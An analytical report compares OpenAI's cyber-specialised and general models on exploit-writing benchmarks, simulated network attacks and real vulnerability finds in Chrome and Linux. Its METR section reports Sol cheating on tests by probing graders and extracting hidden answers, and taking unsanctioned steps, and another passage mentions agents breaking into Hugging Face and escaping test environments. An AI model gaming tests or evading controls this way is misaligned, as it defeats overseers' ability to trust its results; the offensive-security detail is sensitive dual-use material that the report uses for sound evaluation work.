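To measure skill as well as willingness, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol on four tests at the August release, and each did better on two. GPT-5.6 Cyber did better on one test of turning known flaws into exploits and another of finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them, and on a harder exploit-writing test focused on one part of the Chrome browser.

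OpenAI ran all four tests itself. Two, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, are public benchmarks designed mainly by university researchers, so others can study how they work. The other two are internal. OpenAI's written account ranks the models but doesn't give their scores, so it's harder to tell how much better one model did than another.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It includes 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 193 are in the Linux kernel and 185 are in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments.

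For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program. The agent has to develop it into an exploit that runs unauthorized code, which often means taking control of the program.

Each target contains a secret string called a flag, which changes from run to run. The agent can read the flag only by breaking in, so submitting the right one proves that the exploit worked. A separate AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the assigned flaw, and partial progress earns no credit.

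The judge makes a large difference to the scores. In results published in May, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. For the other 90, it broke in another way, often through a more useful flaw it found nearby. That also takes skill, but counting it would make it harder to compare models on the same problem. The judging looks reliable, since a judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with human experts on all 58 attempts they labelled.

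A score on ExploitGym doesn't measure how often a model would succeed against real systems, because the benchmark by default switches off several standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When Wang and colleagues turned these defences back on and had GPT-5.5 retry the 120 tasks it had solved, it solved 21 of them.

The benchmark also lowers scores by giving each agent only one attempt per task and two hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came first in May with 157 successes, kept solving new tasks well after two hours when the researchers allowed it six. The researchers do not have a working exploit for every task, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the highest possible score is unknown.

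In August, GPT-5.6 Cyber beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. This result is better evidence of skill than the model's 95% completion rate, since an answer on ExploitGym counts only if the exploit works. But a gain was most likely on this kind of task, because OpenAI had trained the model specifically to develop exploits.

OpenAI's previous cyber model had outperformed its base model in June. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported scores on three tests, including SEC-bench Pro, in which a model must find and demonstrate flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines.

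| Test, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain in percentage points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 21% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 18% |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 | 18% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber failed about a fifth less often than GPT-5.5 on each test, so the June training seems to have helped fairly evenly across the three kinds of work. The gain on ExploitGym looks much larger than the others because GPT-5.5 had the most room to improve there. The August results were less even across the tests.

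### Finding new flaws and judging their severity

ExploitGym starts from known flaws. In one internal test, OpenAI instead gives a model the current release of an open-source project and tells it to look for new flaws. The model has to write proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest impact it can achieve and a technical account of what it found.

The score depends on the severity of the flaws, the quality of the model's account of them, and calibration, meaning how well the model's description of the danger matches the real danger. In the online shop, a flaw that lets any stranger download the whole customer list is much more urgent than one that works only for someone who already has the administrator's password. If a model calls both critical, the shop's programmer has to work out which to fix first.

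Testing on the current release lets a model find flaws that nobody has published, which cannot have been in its training data as old flaws may have been. But there is no complete list of right answers, so a person or another model has to assess each finding. OpenAI does not explain who or what does this, or how many projects the test covers.

GPT-5.6 Cyber with Daybreak Red access beat Sol with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI credits to Cyber's specialised training. That training had two aims, and either could have raised the score. The model may have become better at finding serious flaws, or it may have been more willing to demonstrate them. Sol might decline or answer cautiously when asked for an exploit with the greatest possible impact, and OpenAI does not report how often that happened.

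### Finding and reporting flaws

In the other internal test, called Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, the agent searches a project that contains at least one known flaw. It gets open-ended instructions and can earn points for known or new flaws. It scores well by finding severe flaws that someone could act on, writing a working proof of concept and submitting a good report.

Both GPT-5.6 models improved on GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower than Sol. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6 Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

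That would be a fairly minor weakness, since a user could ask for more detail or have Sol write up the findings. But OpenAI gives no separate scores for the flaws, proofs of concept and reports, so it is hard to rule out that GPT-5.6 Cyber also found fewer or less serious flaws. Its win on the severity test makes this less likely but doesn't settle it, because that test also counts the quality of the write-up. If the model lost points for brief reports there too, its findings must have been good enough to make up for them.

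Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, the result matters to defenders, because a maintainer who receives a report with little detail has to work out how to reproduce the flaw and where to fix it. Sol, which is easier to get, may therefore be the better choice for a routine search of a company's own code.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench also tests exploit writing, but all of its 41 flaws are in V8. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose V8 because it runs on billions of devices and has unusually strong defences. They wanted to see how far a model gets when it fails to complete an exploit, so they divided the work into 16 measurable capabilities on five levels:

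1. The model reaches the faulty code.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. It gains some control over V8's memory, but stays inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage.
4. It reads or changes memory outside that sandbox.
5. It takes control of the program and runs code of its own.

Software, not an AI judge, checks each level. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The grader runs three rounds with new values, so a model cannot pass by guessing or by reusing an old answer.

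OpenAI describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because more defences stay on, including the V8 sandbox, and because the agent gets less information about the flaw. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch that repaired the flaw, whereas ExploitGym normally gives it an input that triggers the flaw instead.

In May, few models could finish these tasks. Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so with none of them under the standard conditions, and with one when it worked through OpenAI's Codex tool.

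In August, Sol with Blue access came first under the standard limit of 300 turns and used tokens more efficiently than GPT-5.6 Cyber. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool, such as running a command. When OpenAI raised the limit to 600 turns, the gap between the two models narrowed.

The choice of limit affects which model looks better. Lee and Brumley count turns because a spending limit would penalise models with higher prices, and a time limit would penalise models running on slow servers. But a turn limit favours a model that takes a few large steps over one that takes many small ones. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, so part of Sol's lead probably came from needing fewer turns, and GPT-5.6 Cyber could have written some of the exploits it missed if it had been given more. OpenAI does not report that the gap closed, and even if it had, a customer would pay for the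 additional turns.

ExploitBench tests models on only 41 flaws, so small differences in score may also be luck. A single flaw can change a model's overall score by up to 2.4 percentage points. If Sol led by only a few points, one or two flaws could account for the lead.

The benchmark was nearly obsolete by then. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have had prior knowledge of some answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. Knowledge of old flaws could have helped both August models too, but probably about equally, since GPT-5.6 Cyber is built on Sol. OpenAI later made a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and reported results on it for Astra and Sol.

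### Why scores from different months do not line up

OpenAI has published ExploitGym results with most of its recent releases. The November scores come from *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a Korean programming forum post that summarises OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber.

| Month in 2026 | ExploitGym results | Details |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5: 13.4% | 898 tasks, with two hours for each |
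| June | GPT-5.5: 25.95%; GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as much as in May |
| July | Sol ahead of earlier OpenAI models | 869 tasks, with limits of two and six hours |
| August | GPT-5.6 Cyber ahead of Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber | A new internal version in isolated environments |
| September | Astra ahead of Sol | 869 tasks, offline, with a limit on tokens instead of time |
| November | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1%; Astra: 42.4%; GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | Astra in a version with fewer refusals |

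GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than the model it replaced when OpenAI tested the two together in August. In the separate June and November results, it scored 7.4 points lower than the older model. The most likely explanation is that the test had changed and become harder.

Test conditions can change a model's score considerably. GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks in May, while its June score would correspond to 233. A longer time limit might explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks in May.

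Later changes to the tests may have lowered scores. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tightened the controls on its tests. In the version of ExploitGym that it used for Astra in September, agents have no internet connection and cannot install more software during a task. OpenAI wanted to make it harder for agents to escape from the test environment or to earn points without doing the intended work, but the restrictions also remove tools that an agent might use for that work.

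The smaller number of tasks has little effect by comparison. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 29 of the missing tasks, dropping them would raise its May score only from 13.4% to 13.8%.

OpenAI also changed how it scored ExploitBench. In July, it gave a model five attempts at each flaw and scored it on the share of 16 capabilities it showed in at least one attempt. From September, a model that ran its own code received full marks for the flaw, even if it had not shown all the other capabilities. A model that ran its own code but showed only 12 of the 16 capabilities would have scored 75% for the flaw in July and 100% in September.

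Scores are therefore comparable only within a single release. In November, GPT-6 Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Cyber by 16.4 points, but most of that gain came from Astra, the general model it was built on. A version of Astra with fewer refusals scored 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the extra cybersecurity training accounts for roughly the other 6 points.

### Effort and refusals

The November comparison shows fairly clearly what specialized training adds, because OpenAI had reduced refusals in both GPT-6 models. The August comparison between GPT-5.6 Cyber and Sol is harder to interpret because the two models differ in how much reasoning they do and how often they refuse, as well as in skill.

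GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol, which gives it more chances to notice a mistake or try another approach. This may explain part of its lead on ExploitGym. A fairer test of skill would give both models the same number of tokens. OpenAI could have run one, since in July it plotted ExploitGym success against the number of tokens a model produced so that readers could make this kind of comparison.

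Refusals can lower a general model's score even when it has the necessary skill. In the extreme case, a test run with the outer filters on measures the filters and almost nothing of the model's ability. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked it before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

The researchers avoided this in their main experiments by using OpenAI's trusted-access programme, although GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the 898 tasks. These refusals probably had little effect on its score, because it solved about 6% of the other tasks and at that rate would have solved only about two of the 36.

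Sol follows a stricter policy than GPT-5.4 and may have lost more points to refusals. But it outscored OpenAI's earlier models on ExploitGym in July, so it cannot have refused nearly as large a share of tasks there as the 98% of requests it left unanswered in the completion test. It may be more willing to write an exploit for a practice target than to carry out the requests in the completion test.

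Both complications tend to favour GPT-5.6 Cyber. Refusals can only lower Sol's scores, and more thinking usually raises a model's score, although the turn limit on ExploitBench may have worked against GPT-5.6 Cyber, the slower model. GPT-5.6 Cyber's two wins may therefore overstate how much skill the training added. The complications are less likely to explain Sol's two wins, since Sol was more likely to refuse.

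The training seems to have made GPT-5.6 Cyber better at some of the tasks OpenAI trained it for, but not at security work in general.

| Test | Effect of the special training, compared with Sol | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Helped | GPT-5.6 Cyber uses more tokens, and Sol may have refused some tasks |
| Internal test of new flaws and their severity | Helped | Sol may have held back on exploits with the greatest impact |
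| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Hurt | OpenAI blames short reports but gives no separate scores for the parts of the test |
| ExploitBench, 300 turns | Did not help, and may have hurt | The limit favours models that work in fewer steps, and there are only 41 flaws |
| ExploitBench, 600 turns | Did not help, though the gap was smaller | OpenAI does not state how much of Sol's lead remained |

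## What outside testers found in closely related models

As of early December 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have published a test of GPT-5.6 Cyber. Several have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and their results show roughly what GPT-5.6 Cyber could do before its extra training. A comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and its base model, GPT-6 Astra, gives some idea of what such training adds.

### Breaking into simulated networks

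The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts without any passwords and has to find flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

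OpenAI reported that Sol completed the whole attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that Sol also had the best result in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good at this attack, a gap this wide would still appear about 7% of the time. AISI recorded 3 successes out of 10 for GPT-5.5 in another round of testing, and using that score raises the chance to about 18%. Sol is probably better at this attack than GPT-5.5, but Sol's true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

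The Last Ones is also easier than a real break-in. The model starts inside the network, which contains flaws AISI planted to make the attack possible. No security staff are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way through them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

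Sol failed even though AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards and a setup mistake had given all three models more access to internal systems than intended. According to Thesis9, more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped. GPT-5.6 Cyber might also have done better, but its gains over Sol on OpenAI's own benchmarks were mixed, so there is little reason to expect it would have matched Astra.

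AISI also found that the best open-weight models it tested matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, which helps to estimate how long defenders' head start might last. If the same gap applied to Sol, which reached the public in July 2026, a model of similar ability would become available for anyone to download between November 2026 and February 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will keep up with the largest recent jumps in ability.

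### Attacking real products

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces a benchmark that tests models on real products instead of simulated companies. The targets include phones, databases and online services with their usual defences in place. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the model gets no hint about where to look, only a goal that the testers can verify, such as running code outside a sandbox.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%. Each success required defeating the security of a product in current use. In one widely used database system, Sol found a way for someone with a read-only account to run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit this flaw.

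In another challenge, Sol had to escape a sandbox. In the software's public code, it found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, so Sol worked out what the fix was for and built an exploit chain around the flaw. It finished five hours after the fix appeared, and four days before users could install a version that included it. A public fix can therefore help attackers before users can install it, which makes fast patching more important.

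Irregular nevertheless judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws, and Sol's successes cost about the same or slightly more. The two models were also close on Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 medium and hard tasks, each with a single goal. Both solved every task at least once.

| Type of single-goal task | Sol, average success | GPT-5.5, average success |
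|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 98% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 92% |
| Avoiding detection | 56% | 54% |

Sol's weakest result was on avoiding detection, which The Last Ones does not test. Sol might do worse than 7 out of 10 against a company whose security team was watching.

Sol was also unreliable at longer operations. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through many stages, it solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. A failed attempt can alert a real target, so an intruder may not get the second chance that a penetration tester has in a practice environment. Irregular found that Sol got worse when it had to keep a long plan consistent or make quick decisions, and struggled against well-defended targets.

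Sol was only slightly better than GPT-5.5 in Irregular's tests but succeeded far more often on The Last Ones. Luck may be part of the reason, but small improvements at single tasks also add up over a long attack. If a model had an independent 95% chance of completing each of the 32 steps, it would finish about 2 attempts in 10. With a 99% chance, it would finish about 7. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

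### Cheating on tests

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, had trouble scoring Sol. It found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the rules of a task to get a better score. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its draft answers to find out how the test would grade the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

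METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
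| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol could do. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

These were software tasks. Cheating is harder to define in a security test, where finding an unexpected way in is often the skill being tested. In ExploitGym, a judge rejects exploits that use the wrong flaw. FrontierCyber avoids much of the problem by accepting any route to the goal, so Sol's use of the developers' recent repair was a fair success. But a model could still attack the scoring system instead of the target, so a score is of little use unless the testers have checked for that.

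GPT-5.6 Cyber may have inherited Sol's habit of taking shortcuts. If so, a user who asks for a working exploit could receive one that passes an automatic check without proving that the flaw is real. Rerunning the exploit on a fresh copy of the software that the model couldn't have altered would catch some of these cases. OpenAI reported that during an AISI range test, Sol also took steps that the institute considered unsanctioned, so its shortcuts were not confined to METR's tasks.

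METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI and outside testers could see the cheating, they would probably also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, because that model might only have learned to hide its cheating.

METR's evaluation was not fully independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Irregular also worked with OpenAI on its assessments.

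### What special training added to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular has since run FrontierCyber on newer models, including GPT-6 Cyber. The set of challenges has changed each time, so results are comparable only between models in the same row of this table.

| Challenges in the set | Results |
|---|---|
| 197 | Sol: 19 (9.6%) |
| 226 | Sol: 34 (15.0%); GPT-6 Astra: 86 (38.1%) |
| 288 | GPT-6 Astra: 96 (33.3%); GPT-6 Cyber: 90 (31.3%) |

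GPT-6 Cyber, which had the special training, solved six fewer challenges than Astra, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error is about 3.9 points, so the special training could have lowered the success rate by as much as 10 points or raised it by as much as 6.

Both models faced the same challenges, so their results are not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably smaller. If both had solved the same 80 challenges, for example, GPT-6 Cyber would have solved 10 that Astra did not, and Astra 16 that GPT-6 Cyber did not. Two equally good models would split those 26 challenges at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the six-challenge gap could easily be due to chance.

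Changes in testing can shift scores by more than this gap. Sol's averages on the single-goal tasks were four to six points lower in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* than in the laboratory's first assessment.

A better general model made a much larger difference. Astra solved 52 more of the 226 challenges than Sol, a gain of 23 percentage points. The success rate rose most, from 14% to 63%, on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. In one challenge, Irregular switched off a browser's outer sandbox, which an attacker would normally have to escape as well.

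The comparison may understate how much training can improve skill alone, because GPT-6 Cyber's training to stay within authorised targets may have made it give up some routes that Astra would try. GPT-6 Cyber outperformed the less restricted version of Astra on ExploitGym, where the model starts from a known flaw instead of finding its own way in. Special training may therefore help more with writing exploits than with finding where to attack.

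Irregular found that GPT-6 Cyber had an advantage on long tasks. This is compatible with the nearly equal scores on FrontierCyber, because a slightly more reliable model gains most on tasks with many steps where it could fail. The advantage could also come from fewer refusals. It may matter more to penetration testers than the total number of challenges solved, since their work often involves many steps.

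GPT-5.6 Cyber's likely score on FrontierCyber is harder to estimate. Sol was a weaker starting point than Astra, so special training may have improved it more. In June, such training cut GPT-5.5's failures by about a fifth on OpenAI's benchmarks. The same improvement on the set of 226 would raise Sol's 34 successes to about 70, not far below Astra's 86. If the training had as little effect as it did on Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber would stay close to 34. The lower figure seems more likely, because Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber on two of OpenAI's four tests in August.

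## Flaws found in real software and what customers reported

OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6 Cyber to search for flaws in widely used software. In August it reported finding flaws in Google's Chrome browser, a mobile operating system, a database and an operating system kernel. It named only Chrome, so outsiders can check only that case in any detail.

### The Chrome case

After the model finished training, OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape V8's own sandbox. The researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google. One of the flaws is now listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

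The flaw was in V8's optimising compiler, which makes a page's JavaScript run faster. Programs keep much of their data in numbered lists, and V8 normally checks that a position in a list exists before reading or changing the data there. The compiler leaves out this check to save time when the position cannot fall outside the list. But it had also skipped an earlier check on the conversion of a value to a whole number, so the position could be much larger than the compiler had allowed for. A malicious page could then read or overwrite memory outside the list.

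MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. A victim would only have to open the malicious page, but the attacker's code would still run inside a sandbox, which would limit the damage. Escaping V8's sandbox required the second flaw, and OpenAI does not claim to have also broken Chrome's outer sandbox. As of 23 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks that used the published flaw.

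Mondoo's *CHROME-2026-07-16* (2026) reproduces Google's release note, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026) lists the notices for other products that contain Chrome's code. Together with the catalogue entry, they give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reported the flaw to Google |
| 16 July | Google released a repaired version of Chrome |
| 17 July | Notice for Microsoft's Edge browser |
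| 20 July | The flaw's entry appeared in the CVE list |
| 28 July | Notice for Debian, a version of Linux |
| 10 August | OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Cyber had found the flaw |
| 20 August | Notice for FreeBSD, another operating system |

These records confirm that the flaw was real and serious and that OpenAI reported it, but they do not show which model found it. Google's note credits "OpenAI Codex Security (amyb)", the name of OpenAI's code-scanning tool followed by what looks like a user name. Only OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Cyber found the flaw. If it did, the model had finished training by 6 July, five weeks before its release.

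The second flaw is harder to trace. Google credited OpenAI with reporting only one of the seven flaws fixed in that Chrome update, CVE-2026-15903. A larger update later in July fixed another V8 flaw, which Google (2026) credited to a researcher at Calif.io working with Codex Security. The researcher had reported it on 12 June, and nothing published connects it to OpenAI's pair. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) credits the reporter of CVE-2026-15903 with one more flaw, but it is in a different part of the browser.

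The second flaw therefore appears to have no public number. OpenAI wrote that Google had fixed "the vulnerability", in the singular, so it is unclear whether both flaws have been fixed. Google sometimes keeps the details of a flaw private until most users have updated, so the lack of public information does not rule out a fix.

OpenAI does not say how long the search took, how much its researchers helped, or how many false alarms the model raised. It also does not report giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same task. OpenAI's earlier models had already found flaws in V8, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that the company's researchers had disclosed five exploitable ones.

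XBOW, a company that uses AI for security testing, has since gone further with a public model. It spent 2 to 7 August combining three Chrome flaws into an attack that also escaped the outer sandbox. Google has fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that such an attack used to take a four-person team six to nine months.

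The six days partly reflect the skill of XBOW's staff, specialists who split the job into narrower tasks for several agents. Still, their success makes it hard to argue that finding and chaining flaws in Chrome required GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Chrome case is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Cyber can do this work, but not that it outperforms Sol.

Discoveries of new Chrome flaws have also become much more common over the past year. Google fixed 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome 149 alone, several times as many as in all of 2025. SecurityWeek attributes the surge mostly to AI and reports that it led Google in April to lower its rewards for Chrome flaws. The July update that fixed the second Codex Security flaw covered 370 vulnerabilities, most of which Google had found itself.

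### Finds in unnamed products

OpenAI's other three claims are larger but say less about what it found:

| Product | What OpenAI reported in August | Public confirmation by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A popular mobile operating system | At least five flaws, including a chain that gives an untrusted app more control over the phone | None found |
| A popular database | Three critical flaws, including a way to run code on the server from elsewhere | None found |
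| A popular operating system kernel | More than 400 flaws that can lead to privilege escalation | None found, though the kernel may be Linux |

If the claims are accurate, the flaws are serious. Phones keep apps separate so that a game cannot read the messages in a banking app, and a chain like the one OpenAI describes could break that separation. The database flaw could let an intruder run programs on the machine that stores a company's records. A kernel flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a computer become its administrator.

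OpenAI had a good reason not to name the products, since naming one before its users can install a fix helps attackers find the flaw. That reason had weakened by early December, almost four months after OpenAI's post, because many security researchers publish a flaw after 90 days whether or not the maker has fixed it. OpenAI said in August that it was working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers on disclosure and fixes. No public notice since then appears to credit GPT-5.6 Cyber with finding any of these flaws.

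OpenAI wrote that the kernel flaws "can lead to" privilege escalation, but did not say how many it had tested with a working exploit. A crash that might give an attacker control is a much less significant finding than a program that takes control. OpenAI also did not say how many of the 400 flaws other people had already found.

### The Linux study

OpenAI published much more about kernel flaws on 4 November, the day before it released GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of AI agents that searched the Linux kernel, wrote exploits for what it found and proposed repairs. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a detailed Russian account, explains how the work proceeded:

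1. Agents picked out the code most likely to contain flaws, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of the total, and searched it for candidates.
2. They tried to trigger each candidate on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer, and discarded the false alarms.
3. They developed the remaining tests into exploits that worked on ordinary versions of Linux with the usual defences on.
4. They wrote patches, and a person then checked every exploit and patch.

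The system identified 1,724 flaws. For 948 of them, it produced exploits that give an ordinary user "root" (administrator) access to Linux. For another 291, the exploits leaked confidential information. The run took 30 hours, according to Amprazis (2026) in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*.

Accounts of the study disagree about which model did this. OpenAI calls it "our cyber model". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes Axios, names GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) describes the model as unreleased. That fits GPT-6 Cyber, which came out the day after the study, but not GPT-5.6 Cyber, which had been out since August. GPT-6 Cyber is therefore more likely, although the older models may have helped.

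None of these accounts reports a separate result for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Shao reported that GPT-6 Cyber's 948 exploits were more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in July, so Sol produced fewer than 190. GPT-5.6 Cyber's 400 kernel flaws aren't directly comparable with either total, because those totals count working exploits, while OpenAI's August figure counts flaws that could lead to one. The August search may also have used different tools, more time or another kernel. The 400 flaws are described too loosely to show how much the special training helped.

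#### What the exploits cost

OpenAI said the run cost $1.2 million in API charges, or about $1,280 per root exploit. OpenNET compares the cost per exploit with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests such as Pwn2Own pay for an exploit of this kind, 16 to 55 times as much.

The comparison makes the exploits look cheaper than they were, because a contest prize has to cover a person's time, while the $1.2 million leaves out the wages of the people who built the system and checked its results. If checking one exploit and its patch took two hours, checking all 948 would take one person about a year of full-time work.

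The exploits also varied in value. OpenNET reports that 21 of the root exploits worked in kernelCTF, a Google contest in which participants attack a version of Linux hardened to give them fewer ways in. Dividing the whole bill by those 21 gives about $58,000 each, which is within the range of the contest's prizes. OpenAI was not searching only for flaws that would work there, so a narrower search might cost less. Still, 21 is a lot for a single run, since all other kernelCTF participants in 2026 had together demonstrated 26.

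Low costs help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker with a comparable model could stop at the first working exploit, perhaps after spending a few thousand dollars, while the defender has to keep looking because an attacker could use any flaw left in the kernel. But to use any of the 948 flaws, an attacker first needs a foothold on the computer, such as a stolen account or a malicious program that the user has run, so the flaws are most dangerous as a later step in an exploit chain.

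#### Duplicate findings

OpenAI counted each of the 948 flaws once, but it was not always the first to find them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that share applies to the 948, around 630 were new.

Rediscovering a flaw can still be useful, because people may discuss a bug without realising that an attacker could use it, and a working exploit shows the maintainers that it is urgent. Duplicates are also a sign that attackers could be finding the same flaws. SiliconANGLE reported that, before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn. If the patch was the reason, several teams had been relying on the same flaw, but the withdrawals may have had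 other causes.

Maintainers, though, have to read each duplicate and compare it with earlier reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a system built by Trail of Bits that looks for variants of old vulnerabilities, merges repeated findings, filters out likely false alarms and sends only the strongest cases to security engineers. This keeps one team's duplicates away from maintainers, but two teams can still report the same flaw independently.

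### The patching backlog

OpenAI's system wrote patches as well as exploits, but a patch only protects users once the maintainers accept it and users install it. OpenAI reports that Linux maintainers are moving quickly, but Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes them as "completely overwhelmed". TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph from the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows a steep rise in the kernel's CVE numbers.

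Those numbers measure the maintainers' finished repairs better than their backlog, because Linux developers normally assign a CVE number only after they have repaired a flaw. The maintainers could be working quickly and still be overwhelmed. OpenAI's run exploited 948 flaws in 30 hours, almost half the near-record total of about 2,000 for a whole kernel release. The kernel team cannot grow nearly as fast as a company can start more agents.

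After maintainers fix a flaw, the fix still has to reach each product that contains the code, and the delay can vary between products. For CVE-2026-15903, Google fixed Chrome ten days after OpenAI's report. The notice for Edge followed a day later, but the notices for Debian and FreeBSD came 12 and 35 days after Google's. Some users may have received the fix before the notice appeared. Until the fix reached them, users were running software with a known flaw whose fix was already public.

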